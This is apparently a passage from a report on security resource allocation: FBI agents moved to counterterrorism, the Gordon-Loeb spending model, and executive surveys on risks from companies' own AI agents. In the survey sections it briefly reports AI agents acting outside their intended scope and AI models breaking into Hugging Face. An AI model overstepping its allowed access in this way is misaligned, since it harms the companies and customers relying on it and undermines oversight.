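The evidence that threats compete for resources is much stronger, and some of the best concerns the FBI. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the bureau moved agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, examined whether this shift weakened enforcement against white-collar crime, such as fraud and insider trading, and whether such crime then increased.

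Nguyen used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places where something shifted a lot with the change in places where it shifted less. A before-and-after comparison of the whole country could not separate the effect of moving agents from the effects of the economy and much else that changed at the same time as the attacks. Suppose one field office moves many agents to counterterrorism, and the fraud cases it refers to prosecutors fall from 200 a year to 120. Another office moves few agents, and its referrals fall from 200 to 170. The second office's fall of 30 is taken as the change that was happening everywhere. The first office's referrals fell by 80, so the estimated effect of moving more agents is the remaining 50.

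This works only if referrals at both offices would have changed by the same amount without the shift. An office might have spared more agents because fraud there was already declining, in which case its referrals would have fallen anyway. Nguyen therefore used differences in the Muslim population across the United States, which should affect how far an office shifted but not the local trend in fraud.

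The choice reflects how the FBI set its targets. The civil-liberties site Privacy SOS recounts a 2003 *Newsweek* report that top aides to the FBI's director had told all 56 field offices to count local mosques and draw up demographic profiles, which the bureau would use to set numerical goals for counterterrorism investigations. Nguyen could therefore use the same kind of data to measure the diversion of resources, as The Nation's *We're in the Midst of a White-Collar Crime Wave* explains.

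White-collar crime referrals fell significantly more at FBI offices that shifted further towards counterterrorism. The areas these offices covered also had larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions. These increases matter more than the drop in referrals because they mean that more people lost money, whereas the FBI might only have dropped cases that weren't worth pursuing.

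The main doubt is whether the areas would otherwise have followed the same path. Many Muslim Americans live in large cities, where fraud might have grown faster for other reasons, such as a boom in finance or housing. One measure was banks' reports of suspicious activity, and banks may have scrutinized Muslim customers more closely after the attacks. But neither possibility easily explains why the FBI referred fewer cases, and closer scrutiny by banks wouldn't explain the insider trading.

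In May 2002 the FBI's director moved more than 500 agents into terrorism programs, 400 of them from drug work, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*. A follow-up audit, *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), compared the number of agents the FBI assigned to each kind of work with the number who actually did it.

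| | Fiscal year 2000 | Fiscal year 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field agents assigned to all work | 9,138 | 9,276 | +1.5% |
| Assigned to terrorism | 2,242 | 3,255 | +45% |
| Assigned to white-collar crime | 2,460 | 2,342 | −5% |
| Actually working on white-collar crime | 2,385 | 1,882 | −21% |
| White-collar cases opened | 19,893 | 11,901 | −40% |
| Financial-crime matters referred to federal prosecutors | 6,794 | 4,193 | −38% |

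The FBI planned to take 118 positions from white-collar crime, but the number of agents working on it fell by about 500. Officials said such gaps arose mainly because field offices had instructions to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed. Those instructions set no upper limit, so new terrorism leads could keep taking agents from other work beyond the planned cuts. Similarly, a company that told its security team to investigate every suspected deepfake could leave the team less time to check its AI agents' permissions, and its budget would not show the change.

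Other federal agencies did not fill the gap in bank fraud. The FBI referred 1,700 fewer bank-fraud matters to prosecutors in 2004 than in 2000, while referrals from all other agencies combined went from 757 to 756. Yet in an Office of the Inspector General survey of state and local law enforcement, 9% of respondents said the FBI's shift had harmed their own white-collar investigations, while 61% reported no effect and 11% a positive one. These findings can both be true, because a police department that never handled complex bank fraud would notice little change in its own work when the FBI did less of it.

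### When displacement is justified

The FBI's shift shows that moving resources to one threat can increase the harm from another. It is not evidence that a vivid attack distorted anyone's judgement, because the FBI's leaders made the shift deliberately, and the director consulted federal prosecutors and the heads of the field offices before the 2002 transfers. Whether the shift was a misallocation depends on how much terrorism the extra agents prevented, which neither Nguyen's results nor the staffing figures measure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Criminal referrals by FBI plummet*, John Miller, an assistant director of the FBI, defended the new emphasis as necessary and effective.

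The FBI also made its deepest cuts in less valuable work. The number of agents on bank frauds below $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, while the number on larger ones fell only from 287 to 243. Corporate fraud, the bureau's top financial priority, got more agents. An organization that wants to lose as little as possible should cut back in roughly this way. But some prosecutors complained that the FBI had moved experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism, and that the quality of its financial cases had suffered.

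An organization can take on a new threat without neglecting others if it grows by as much as the new work requires. Between 2000 and 2004, the FBI assigned 1,013 more field agents to terrorism, but its total rose by only 138. It would have needed about 11% more agents to avoid taking any from its other work. According to IRE's *FBI's terrorism mission leaves white-collar crime unpunished*, which summarizes a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* investigation, the government had still not replaced at least 2,400 transferred agents five and a half years after the September 11 attacks.

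The bureau's priorities have since changed again. White-collar prosecutions were already falling when TRAC (2025), a research group that analyzes government records, cited news reports that field offices had told agents to spend about a third of their time on immigration. Lucas (2026), in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, reports that the focus on immigration and violent crime has left other priorities understaffed. Counterintelligence was one of the bureau's top two priorities after 2001, so work that benefits from one change in priorities can still be neglected after a later one.

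Adding staff doesn't increase attention to a threat if the new staff work on something else. The Justice Department's Fraud Section grew to 200 lawyers after a 2025 reorganization, but Law360's *Data Reveals Pivot In Feds Financial Fraud Priorities* (2026) found that its expanded market-fraud unit had about a third less capacity to prosecute market-based financial fraud.

A company with a growing security budget can have the same problem if it is short of expert time rather than money. Suppose the insurer raises its budget by 20% and spends the increase on deepfake detection. No other budget line shrinks, so no crowding out appears in the accounts. But only one engineer understands the agent's permissions, and that engineer has 480 hours in the quarter. Installing the detection software takes 300 of those hours and narrowing the permissions would take 250, so the engineer is 70 hours short.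 Paying a contractor to install the software would free enough of the engineer's time, but hiring another analyst to look for phishing emails would not.

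## Does security spending follow expected loss?

The insurer could hire enough engineers and still have them protect the wrong things. Long before companies deployed AI agents, economists worked out how much a firm should spend on a security risk, and other researchers studied how security managers decide. Fairly good evidence shows that managers seldom base their decisions on expected loss, but there is much less evidence that they err by giving outside threats too much weight.

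### How much a risk deserves

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. Let t be the probability of an attack, v the probability that an attack succeeds, and λ the loss if one does. Gordon and Loeb write L for tλ, so a firm that spends nothing more on security expects to lose vL. If losing the list would cost $1m, the chance of an attack is 40% and half of attacks succeed, then L is $400,000 and vL is $200,000.

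Spending z dollars lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They assume that each extra dollar lowers this chance, but by less than the dollar before, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes. The net benefit of spending z is then [v − S(z, v)]L − z, which is greatest at the amount z* where −S_z(z*, v)L = 1. S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending, so at z* the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

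Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For S = v^(αz + 1), the condition above gives z* = (ln y)/(−α ln v), where y = −αvL ln v. Dividing by vL gives (ln y)/y, which reaches its maximum of 1/e when y = e. For S = v/(αz + 1)^β with β = 1, the maximum is only 25%.

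These figures are upper limits rather than targets. The firm in the earlier example expected to lose $20m to outside threats and $8m to its own AI. If it could choose its total budget, it would spend about $3.5m on outside threats, or 17% of that expected loss, and $1.8m on its own AI, or 23%. So a company can't find the right split by spending the same percentage of expected loss on every risk.

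It is also not always best to spend the most on protecting the most vulnerable information. The table shows the optimal spending when L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001.

| Vulnerability v | Expected loss vL | Best spending if S = v/(αz + 1) | Best spending if S = v^(αz + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| 0.9 | $360,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

In the last column, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm is better off accepting the loss. Gordon and Loeb's example is a plan to sell part of a business, which may have leaked so widely that monitoring employees would achieve little. An AI agent that can open every file might belong in either column. If it doesn't need most of its access, removing the excess costs little and works well. If it needs all of it and also reads emails from strangers, it may be so hard to protect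 that the firm would do better not to deploy it, an option the model leaves out.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary maker of household appliances. One of its databases is worth $100m and has an 80% chance of a breach, so the expected loss is $80m. Another is worth the same but has a 20% chance of a breach, so the expected loss is $20m. The company spends $3m protecting the first and $4m protecting the second, although the fourth million only breaks even. It spends less on the larger expected loss because the example assumes that spending reduces risk faster where vulnerability is high. For the same reason, a small budget for securing a company's own AI could be right even if that AI were the larger danger.

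Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule assumes a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about expected loss and not about how uncertain the loss is. It also assumes that the firm faces a single threat and no catastrophic loss, and that it can buy security in small amounts. Mathematicians later extended the rule to many more functions relating security spending to the chance of a breach, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* also cites work by Willemson and Hausken that found exceptions. A large fixed cost is enough to create one. If the only defense against a $1m expected loss is a $600,000 system that removes it completely, the firm should spend 60% of the expected loss.

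The original Gordon-Loeb model leaves out harm to others, which is its most important omission for the risks of AI that a firm deploys itself. Gordon and Loeb added this harm in later work with colleagues. If a firm expects to lose $1m and its customers another $1m, counting both losses raises the ceiling on security spending from $370,000 to $740,000. The original model also leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the CISO, which are central to the incentive explanation.

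### How executives set budgets

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no simple procedure gives the probabilities in their model, so we can rarely tell whether a company spends the right amount. It is easier to study how companies decide what to spend. Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Thirty-one worked for American organizations and 11 in government. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

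Few of the executives calculated a return on security spending. They most often ranked threats by industry best practice or a formal framework, which is a structured list of risks and controls. Past attacks on their own firm came third and quantitative measures fourth. One CISO avoided telling his board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years, because he didn't think executives responded to such arguments. Yet a board could use that estimate to calculate an expected loss of $4 million, or $800,000 a year, and compare it with the price of a control.

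Managers can reduce expected loss without calculating it. A retail CISO treated the loss of personal information other than credit-card records as a top threat because his firm held hundreds of thousands of records containing it, compared with tens of thousands of credit-card records. Frameworks can also make managers consider risks that haven't been in the news, but managers don't always follow them. One security team often ignored the ten worst risks in its own framework and worked on the eleventh because it believed that one was the most important, so either the framework or the team must have badly misjudged the risks.

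Many firms already counted things such as unpatched machines and employees who fell for test phishing emails. The phishing count might mislead managers as BP's injury rate did, though the interviews don't show whether it made executives overlook anything.

Executives ranked regulatory compliance and perceived risk reduction as the two main reasons for security spending. Spending for compliance reflects the regulator's view of which losses matter, which may differ from the company's. A rule about customer data could make a company protect that data from both thieves and employees, but it could also divert money from an unregulated danger. How much compliance spending addresses the risks from a company's own AI therefore depends on what the rules cover.

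Outside government, security teams could often get money easily. When senior managers resisted a request, it was often because they doubted that the team could hire enough people to do the work. Federal agencies had more trouble getting money. One federal CISO said that a new threat he saw in 2014 would have to go into his procurement plan for 2017. A frightening attack could get his attention immediately without changing his spending for three years, which fits the structural explanation better than the psychological one.

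### Spending after a breach

Among the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed, 88% said their security budgets had grown. When asked why senior managers were so supportive, most mentioned recent breaches in the news, particularly the one at the health insurer Anthem. A CISO whose budget had nearly doubled said he had never had a request for money turned down, which he attributed to "the hype".

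Directors' questions can also follow the news. In *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, most of the experts interviewed said that boards without expertise often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" or, after an incident in the media, "Could that happen to us?" Some boards rely on the CISO to teach them about security risks and even about how to oversee the CISO's work. If the CISO thinks mainly about outside attackers, those directors probably will too.

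This is roughly what the psychological explanation predicts, but it doesn't prove that companies overreact. A company that uses the same software as the victim has good reason to ask whether it could be breached too. The Gordon-Loeb model gives some idea of how large a reaction would be reasonable. For a risk with an expected loss of $8m, the best spending was $1.8m. If a breach at a similar company doubles the estimated loss to $16m, the best spending rises to $3m, an increase of 64%. Doubling the budget would make sense only if the estimated loss rose to about 2.7 times its old value.

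That assumes the old budget was right. If the company had been spending only $0.9m, it should double its budget even if it learned nothing new from the breach. Such underspending may have been common, since Moore and colleagues say many firms had underfunded security for years. Five executives in their study, whose firms had not had recent security problems, still felt they had too little support. A lack of recent problems is weak evidence of safety, so a scare at another company might have brought those firms' spending closer to the right amount.

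A company's own breach can also lead to careful planning. One large retailer was ready to invest heavily after a well-publicized breach, but it recruited a new CISO to work out where the money should go and how quickly the company could use it. By contrast, two interviews from one country outside the United States suggested that firms there would worry about security once something happened to someone they knew. This fits Pachur's finding that people judge risks by what has happened to their acquaintances.

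Comparing budgets before and after a breach can't separate overreaction from learning, because attackers may also have become more dangerous. A better test would compare firms that use the software the attackers exploited with similar firms that don't. Both groups read the same news, but only the firms with the software learn of a weakness in their own systems. If both groups raised their budgets equally, they would probably be reacting to the news, but if the exposed firms raised theirs more, at least part of the increase would be learning. The same data could show whether spending on insider controls fell after an outside attack, which would be evidence that spending on outside threats crowds it out.

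### Whether experience helps

Most of the experiments behind the psychological explanation used students or other lay people, so it matters whether security professionals judge risks better. *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) surveyed executives responsible for information systems and found an optimistic bias, the tendency to think misfortune is less likely to happen to oneself than to others. The bias was greater when executives compared their firm with more distant ones that shared less information with it, and it was related to how controllable they thought the threats were. The same researchers had found optimism among ordinary computer users in *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (2005).

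Moore and colleagues' interviews show a similar pattern. Of the executives interviewed, 46% thought their own organization spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought their peers did. Another 29% said their peers spent money in the wrong areas, an answer the question hadn't offered. Some may have been right that they did better than their peers, since IBM might have picked unusually capable firms, but those peers would probably have said much the same about them.

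The link with control might mean that managers are especially optimistic about their own AI agents, but Rhee and colleagues studied information security in general and did not measure this.

Two related experiments used lotteries to test whether information-security professionals try to minimize expected loss. *Measuring Attitude* (Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues, 2016) examined how professionals choose among risky lotteries. In *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?*, professionals stated how much they would pay to avoid lotteries in which they could only lose, and chose between such lotteries. Someone who minimizes expected loss would pay up to $100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The researchers concluded that the professionals did not minimize expected losses.

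Spending out of proportion to expected loss can be reasonable. If a $10m loss would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, and Gordon and Loeb note that the best investment rises with aversion to risk. People may also pay more to avoid a loss when they don't know its probability. That would favor spending on securing AI agents, whose failure rates are uncertain, over preventing familiar kinds of fraud. So a manager who departs from expected loss may spend either too little or too much on securing the company's own AI.

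Security also takes time to build. If the insurer needs six months to install a monitoring system and waits for an attack before starting, it suffers the loss and still has to pay for the system. Experience doesn't seem to help managers allow for this delay. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) analyzed 1,479 runs of a simulation game in which players had to build defenses, which could take time, without knowing when attacks would come. Experienced professionals understood the delays no better than inexperienced players, though they were better at learning to act early. The conference version, *Decision Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, adds that both groups made similar errors in handling the uncertainty of attacks.

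*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about expertise. It used data from 948 players in 208 sessions of a tabletop game about security decisions, which a major national organization ran over 16 months. The players included security experts, risk analysts and board-level decision-makers, and no group of experts made significantly better decisions than anyone else. Games are an imperfect guide to companies because players don't risk their own budgets or jobs, and the designers decide what counts as a good choice. Still, the results weaken the case that professional experience removes the errors seen in students.

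### Spending badly and favoring outsiders

Managers can spend the wrong amount on security without favoring either kind of risk. In the table, the firm with expected losses of $20m and $8m sets its budgets by the Gordon-Loeb rule, but its estimates may be wrong. Its total cost is its spending plus the remaining loss.

| What the firm believes | Spending on outside threats ($m) | Spending on its own AI ($m) | Share for outside threats | Total cost ($m) |
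|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses at their true size | 3.5 | 1.8 | 66% | 12.6 |
| Both losses at half their true size | 2.2 | 1.0 | 68% | 13.5 |
| Only the loss from its own AI at half its true size | 3.5 | 1.0 | 78% | 12.9 |

General optimism costs this firm more than underrating its own AI alone, but it barely changes how the firm divides spending between outside threats and its own AI. The surveys, lotteries and games mostly concern such general errors. They support the claim that companies spend imperfectly, but researchers would have to compare how managers treat outside and inside risks to show that companies focus too much on outsiders. There is little evidence that they do, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

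Loch, Carr and Warkentin (1992), in *Threats to Information-Systems*, asked executives responsible for information systems how concerned they were about various threats. According to Abu-Musa (2005), in *Investigating the Perceived Threats of Computerized Accounting Information Systems in Developing Countries*, the list had 12 threats. Those near the top included natural disasters, employees accidentally entering bad data or destroying data, poor control over disks and tapes, and hackers. Most of these come from inside the organization or from nature. Loch and colleagues still thought managers misjudged the danger, because managers had connected their computers to networks but continued to think about threats as if they hadn't.

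That complaint can support either side of the argument. The managers underrated outsiders who could now reach their machines, which is the opposite of overemphasizing outside threats. But they also underrated the consequences of a technology their own firms had adopted, much as critics say companies now do with AI agents.

Later surveys often put employees' mistakes near the top of their lists of threats too. Abu-Musa sent questionnaires to 400 Saudi organizations and got 136 usable replies. The leading threats included entry of bad data, accidental destruction of data, shared passwords and computer viruses. But respondents rated how often each threat occurred, so a daily typing error could outrank a rare fraud that cost far more. Abu-Musa criticized earlier studies for listing weak controls, such as poor control over disks and tapes, as threats. Because these controls are the company's own,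 counting their weaknesses as threats makes internal threats look greater.

Deliberate attacks were more prominent in *Enemy at the Gate*, a survey of IT executives about a decade after Loch and colleagues' survey. Of 12 categories of threat, the executives ranked software attacks such as viruses and worms first, with 2,178 points, followed by software failures (1,130), human error (1,101) and espionage or trespass (1,044). Deliberate acts received 55% of all points, while accidents, technical failures and forces of nature received 45%. The executives may have had good reason for this ranking, because several destructive worms had recently spread across the internet. These worms usually got in when an employee opened an infected email or download, so the same incident could count as an outside attack or an inside mistake.

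The best evidence that attention tilts towards hacking is *A longitudinal study of information system threat categories* (2005), which repeated a 1993 study of how security threats divided into categories. The proportions had stayed fairly stable, although hacking had received a great deal of attention in security reports in the meantime. This suggests that discussion had shifted further towards hackers than the threats had. The researchers also concluded that human error was still a significant and "poorly recognized" problem. The study doesn't show that spending had shifted, and a category's share of threats may differ from its share of losses.

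The share of security budgets spent on insider risk would be more direct evidence, but it's hard to measure. One CISO told Moore and colleagues that he couldn't estimate his total security budget because his firm treated security as part of doing business. Another executive had no budget of his own but could fund projects of up to $1m from overhead. Even when a firm has a security budget, the share for insider risk depends on how an accountant labels shared controls such as logs.

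Labels may be even less useful for AI agents. A financial firm in Moore and colleagues' study built its security plan around the main sources of threat, including politically motivated hackers, organized crime, nation-states and insiders. It then chose tools to disrupt each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the removal of data. A plan like this could stop a criminal who takes over the firm's AI agent and tries to steal files. It would be less likely to stop an agent that wrongly cancels a customer's policy during ordinary work, because the mistake involves no attack to disrupt.

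## What companies fear, control and lose with their own AI

Most studies of how managers judge security risks predate AI agents, but since 2025 consultancies and security firms have surveyed thousands of executives about AI. Many of these executives worry at least as much about their own AI as about attackers, which suggests that vivid outside threats don't keep them from noticing the dangers of their own systems. It is harder to establish whether they control their AI and how much harm it does.

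### Worry has moved inward

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* gives the clearest figures on worries about AI because they cover two years. In 2025, 47% of respondents named attackers' growing capabilities as their top concern about generative AI, and 22% named data leaks. A year later, 34% named data leaks and 29% named attackers' growing capabilities. The Forum published these results in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't have caused the change.

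The figures cover only generative AI. Among all cyber risks, CISOs still worried most about ransomware, while chief executives worried more about fraud. Data leaks are also only one part, probably the most familiar, of the risk from AI that companies deploy themselves. A manager who worries that staff will paste a client list into a chatbot may never have considered that an agent could cancel the wrong client's policy.

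Some security leaders were thinking about AI agents by 2025. The cybersecurity firm Team8 interviewed more than 110 security leaders, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Of these, 37% mentioned securing AI agents, and 36% mentioned making sure that employees' use of AI complied with company policy. One in four had also faced an outside threat in the previous year, in the form of an AI-generated attack.

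PwC surveyed 3,934 leaders from 71 countries between May and July 2026. Half of those in security or technology put attacks on AI systems among the five threats they were least prepared for, more than chose any other threat, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the share as 52% and calls this the biggest gap, but the share includes everyone who put these attacks in their top five, not only those who felt least prepared for them. These attacks involve both an outside attacker and a weakness in the company's own AI. An executive who fears them might protect the insurer's agent against manipulation and still overlook the mistakes it makes when no one is attacking it.

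Executives outside security may be less worried. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that senior executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow the principles of responsible AI, though chief executives were more concerned than their colleagues. The gap between executives and consumers fits the idea that people who choose a technology worry less about it than the people it affects. But consumers may worry too much, so the comparison doesn't show that executives worry too little.

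### Policies and working controls

Companies have acted on some of this worry. In the Forum's surveys, the share of companies that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The 64% includes 24% that assess a tool only once, and a single assessment won't catch an agent that gains new permissions later. About a third of companies have no process for checking a tool before they deploy it.

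Controls on agents seem rarer, but some widely quoted figures come from few respondents. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026. In an article about the results, BCG reports that 41% had formal AI governance policies and 23% monitored their agents or logged what they did. The slides, *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), show that only 70 people answered the question about controls, so the 23% is about 16 people. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true share could range from about 14% to 34%. More than a third of the 70 were also piloting agent monitoring, so more of them were working on it than the 23% suggests.

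Security budgets in BCG's survey grew by 12% in 2025, well above the expected 7%. Nearly half of the respondents thought their own company's adoption of AI would increase security spending for another year or two, after which growth would return to normal. So some of the new money probably goes to securing systems the companies run themselves, though the survey doesn't show how much.

Written policies are much more common than evidence that they work. In September, EY (2026) concluded from a survey of 202 senior AI executives at large US public companies that controls were not keeping pace with the use of AI. EY warned that "Formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing" (Geller, 2026, *Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools*). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of respondents had a formal AI governance policy,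 but 26% couldn't detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. About half of those piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) adds that 47% knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

Other surveys give very different figures for AI governance. In IBM's 2026 study of companies that had suffered data breaches, 32% had a governance policy, 33% were still developing one and 35% had none, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*. In Deloitte's survey of 3,235 leaders, 21% said they had a mature governance model for AI agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. All these figures could be accurate, because EY asked large companies whether they had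 a policy, IBM studied companies that had suffered a breach, and Deloitte set a higher bar by asking about maturity.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 57 senior security executives and 536 practitioners. Half of the executives said their organization had a formal AI risk program, compared with 36% of the practitioners, according to FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. The two groups may work for different kinds of organizations, but if their organizations are similar, some executives are counting programs that their own staff don't know about.

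Few surveys measure attention, but IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) comes close. It surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eighty percent said that an AI-related incident, such as an agent failure, a data exposure or a security breach, had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. These boards are clearly aware of the problem, but the survey has no comparable figure for the time they spent on outside threats.

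Only 40% of the organizations where an incident reached top leadership mentioned changing their AI governance policy as a result. Some incidents don't need a policy change, since the right response may be to remove a single permission. Executives also disagreed about who should be accountable for harm an agent causes. The most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, was named by just 17%. So even if a board is responsible for AI risk in general, there may be no manager responsible for a particular agent.

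Thirty-seven percent of the executives had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance. Companies may be estimating the risk from their own AI unusually carefully compared with a decade earlier, when few of the security executives whom Moore and colleagues interviewed calculated the return on any of their spending.

### Tools that staff bring in themselves

A policy does little about shadow AI if nobody knows which tools staff are using. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), technology leaders reported that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. 45% of the leaders said their company had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the 12 months before the survey. That figure doesn't show how many leaks came from unapproved projects, and some of the suspected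 leaks may not have happened.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people from 27 operators of energy, water and communications services for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Only one operator reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. Elsewhere, staff used public chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations and write code, often because the approved tool was late or less capable. Some suppliers had also switched on unassessed AI features in software the operators already used.

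Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to chatbots. At one operator, software that looks for sensitive data leaving the organization raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. But the interviewees knew of no major incidents and no agents that staff had set up in secret. Several considered the harm minor. Many operators preferred monitoring to blocking, and some interviewees feared that a ban would move chatbot use to personal devices, where the company couldn't see it.

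Those operators had noticed the risk and decided to tolerate some of it, which is different from neglecting it. Whether they were right depends partly on how much their monitoring missed. The researchers worry that small exposures accumulate and that, after a serious failure, a company may be unable to reconstruct what happened. An operator that has had no major incidents could still have a large expected loss if a serious failure would be costly enough.

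IBM's studies of breached organizations suggest that shadow AI is a growing problem. In the 2025 edition, one in five organizations reported a breach due to shadow AI (IBM, 2025). In 2026, 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the earlier figure (Cybersecurity Dive). But an unapproved tool can be involved in an incident without causing it, and as more employees use such tools, they will turn up in more incidents for that reason alone.

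### The harm that companies report

BCG's slides compare harm from outside attacks with harm from careless use inside the company. The outside attacks are AI-driven deception of staff, AI-powered malware, AI-enabled fraud and AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws. The inside failures are vulnerable code written by AI, shadow AI and data leaks to AI tools. For each of the seven, between 9% and 14% of respondents reported a significant impact in the past 12 months, so no outside attack was much more likely to cause serious trouble than any inside failure. These percentages don't measure how much money companies lost, though, and a significant impact might be $50,000 at one company and $5m at another.

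BCG's headline figure obscures this balance. BCG reports that 89% of companies experienced "AI-enabled attacks", but that total includes companies that had only inside failures, such as an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. A director who saw only the 89% would overestimate how often outsiders attack.

BCG also found less harm at companies with more controls. Depending on the kind of harm, 18–29% of companies with at least seven controls reported a significant impact, compared with 30–46% of those with three or fewer. The first group had only 18 companies and the second 26, so the difference could be chance. Both groups also reported significant impacts more often than the full survey, where the range was 9–14%, so the people who answered the question about controls may not have been typical even of BCG's respondents.

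In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 65% of enterprises had seen an AI agent act outside its intended scope. Mascellino reports that 29% had suffered a measurable impact, while 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Together these make about 65%, so the overall figure seems to include near misses. The 29% is more useful for estimating losses, although a measurable impact might still be small.

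In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 99% had experienced at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that somebody had to correct, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The survey didn't ask how serious the problems were. Because nearly everyone reported one, the result can't distinguish well-run companies from badly run ones, and it doesn't show whether companies should spend more.

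IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6m, compared with $4.99m for all breaches. ASIS International gave $6m as the average for all breaches, but that figure is for AI-enabled ones. IBM also found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, and that the number of AI-enabled breaches was 56% higher than a year earlier.

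More than 20% of the organizations in the same study reported a breach that targeted their own AI models or applications. The main weaknesses were in the systems around the AI, according to IBM Japan's *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026). Compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs accounted for 27% of these breaches, and badly configured cloud systems for another 27%. This supports the view that ordinary security also protects a company's AI. But the study covers only data breaches, so it leaves out mistakes such as an agent paying the wrong supplier or rejecting valid insurance claims.

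Companies' filings with US securities regulators, like breach statistics, probably capture attacks better than a company's own mistakes. A company that misleads its investors can be sued, which is a reason to trust filings more than surveys. But the risk sections of annual reports mostly describe what could go wrong, and lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents promptly, but it defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's information systems. If an agent used access the company gave it to cancel thousands of policies by mistake, that might not count.

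These sources also all miss failures that the company never detected. Suppose two insurers each have 20 cases a year in which an agent exceeds its scope. The first insurer checks its logs and finds 16, while the second rarely looks and finds two. In a survey, the second insurer would appear eight times safer. This could be a large problem, because 47% of the enterprises that Mascellino described had no reliable inventory of their agents, and about 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Outside attacks also go undetected, but ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment.

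Commercial interests could instead inflate reported harm. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells products that its findings favor. Below the findings, the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) links to products for managing agents' identities. Cequence Security has a similar interest in the survey of agents' behavior. A sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, by asking about near misses and combining them with actual harm, or by asking whether controls "need to improve", which few managers would deny.

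### Before and after July 2026

If a vivid failure changes what leaders worry about, survey answers given after the break-in at Hugging Face should differ from earlier ones. PwC released its results in October 2026, but its survey had ended in July. The measures with figures for two years also predate the break-in.

| Measure | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' capabilities are the top generative-AI concern (World Economic Forum) | 47% | 29% |
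| Data leaks are the top generative-AI concern (World Economic Forum) | 22% | 34% |
| Company assesses the security of its AI tools (World Economic Forum) | 37% | 64% |
| Company lacks AI governance (IBM, breached organizations) | 63% | 68% |
| Company requires IT approval before deploying AI (IBM, breached organizations) | 45% | 38% |
| Company reported a breach of its AI models or applications (IBM, breached organizations) | 13% | Over 20% |

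The two organizations' results on controls moved in opposite directions. IBM's sample contains only companies that have suffered a breach, so it may overrepresent those that fell behind. Its rise from 63% to 68% could also be chance, since each edition covers about 600 organizations. The Forum's much larger increase is better evidence that companies in general were improving, although it measures whether they assess their AI tools, which is easier than controlling them.

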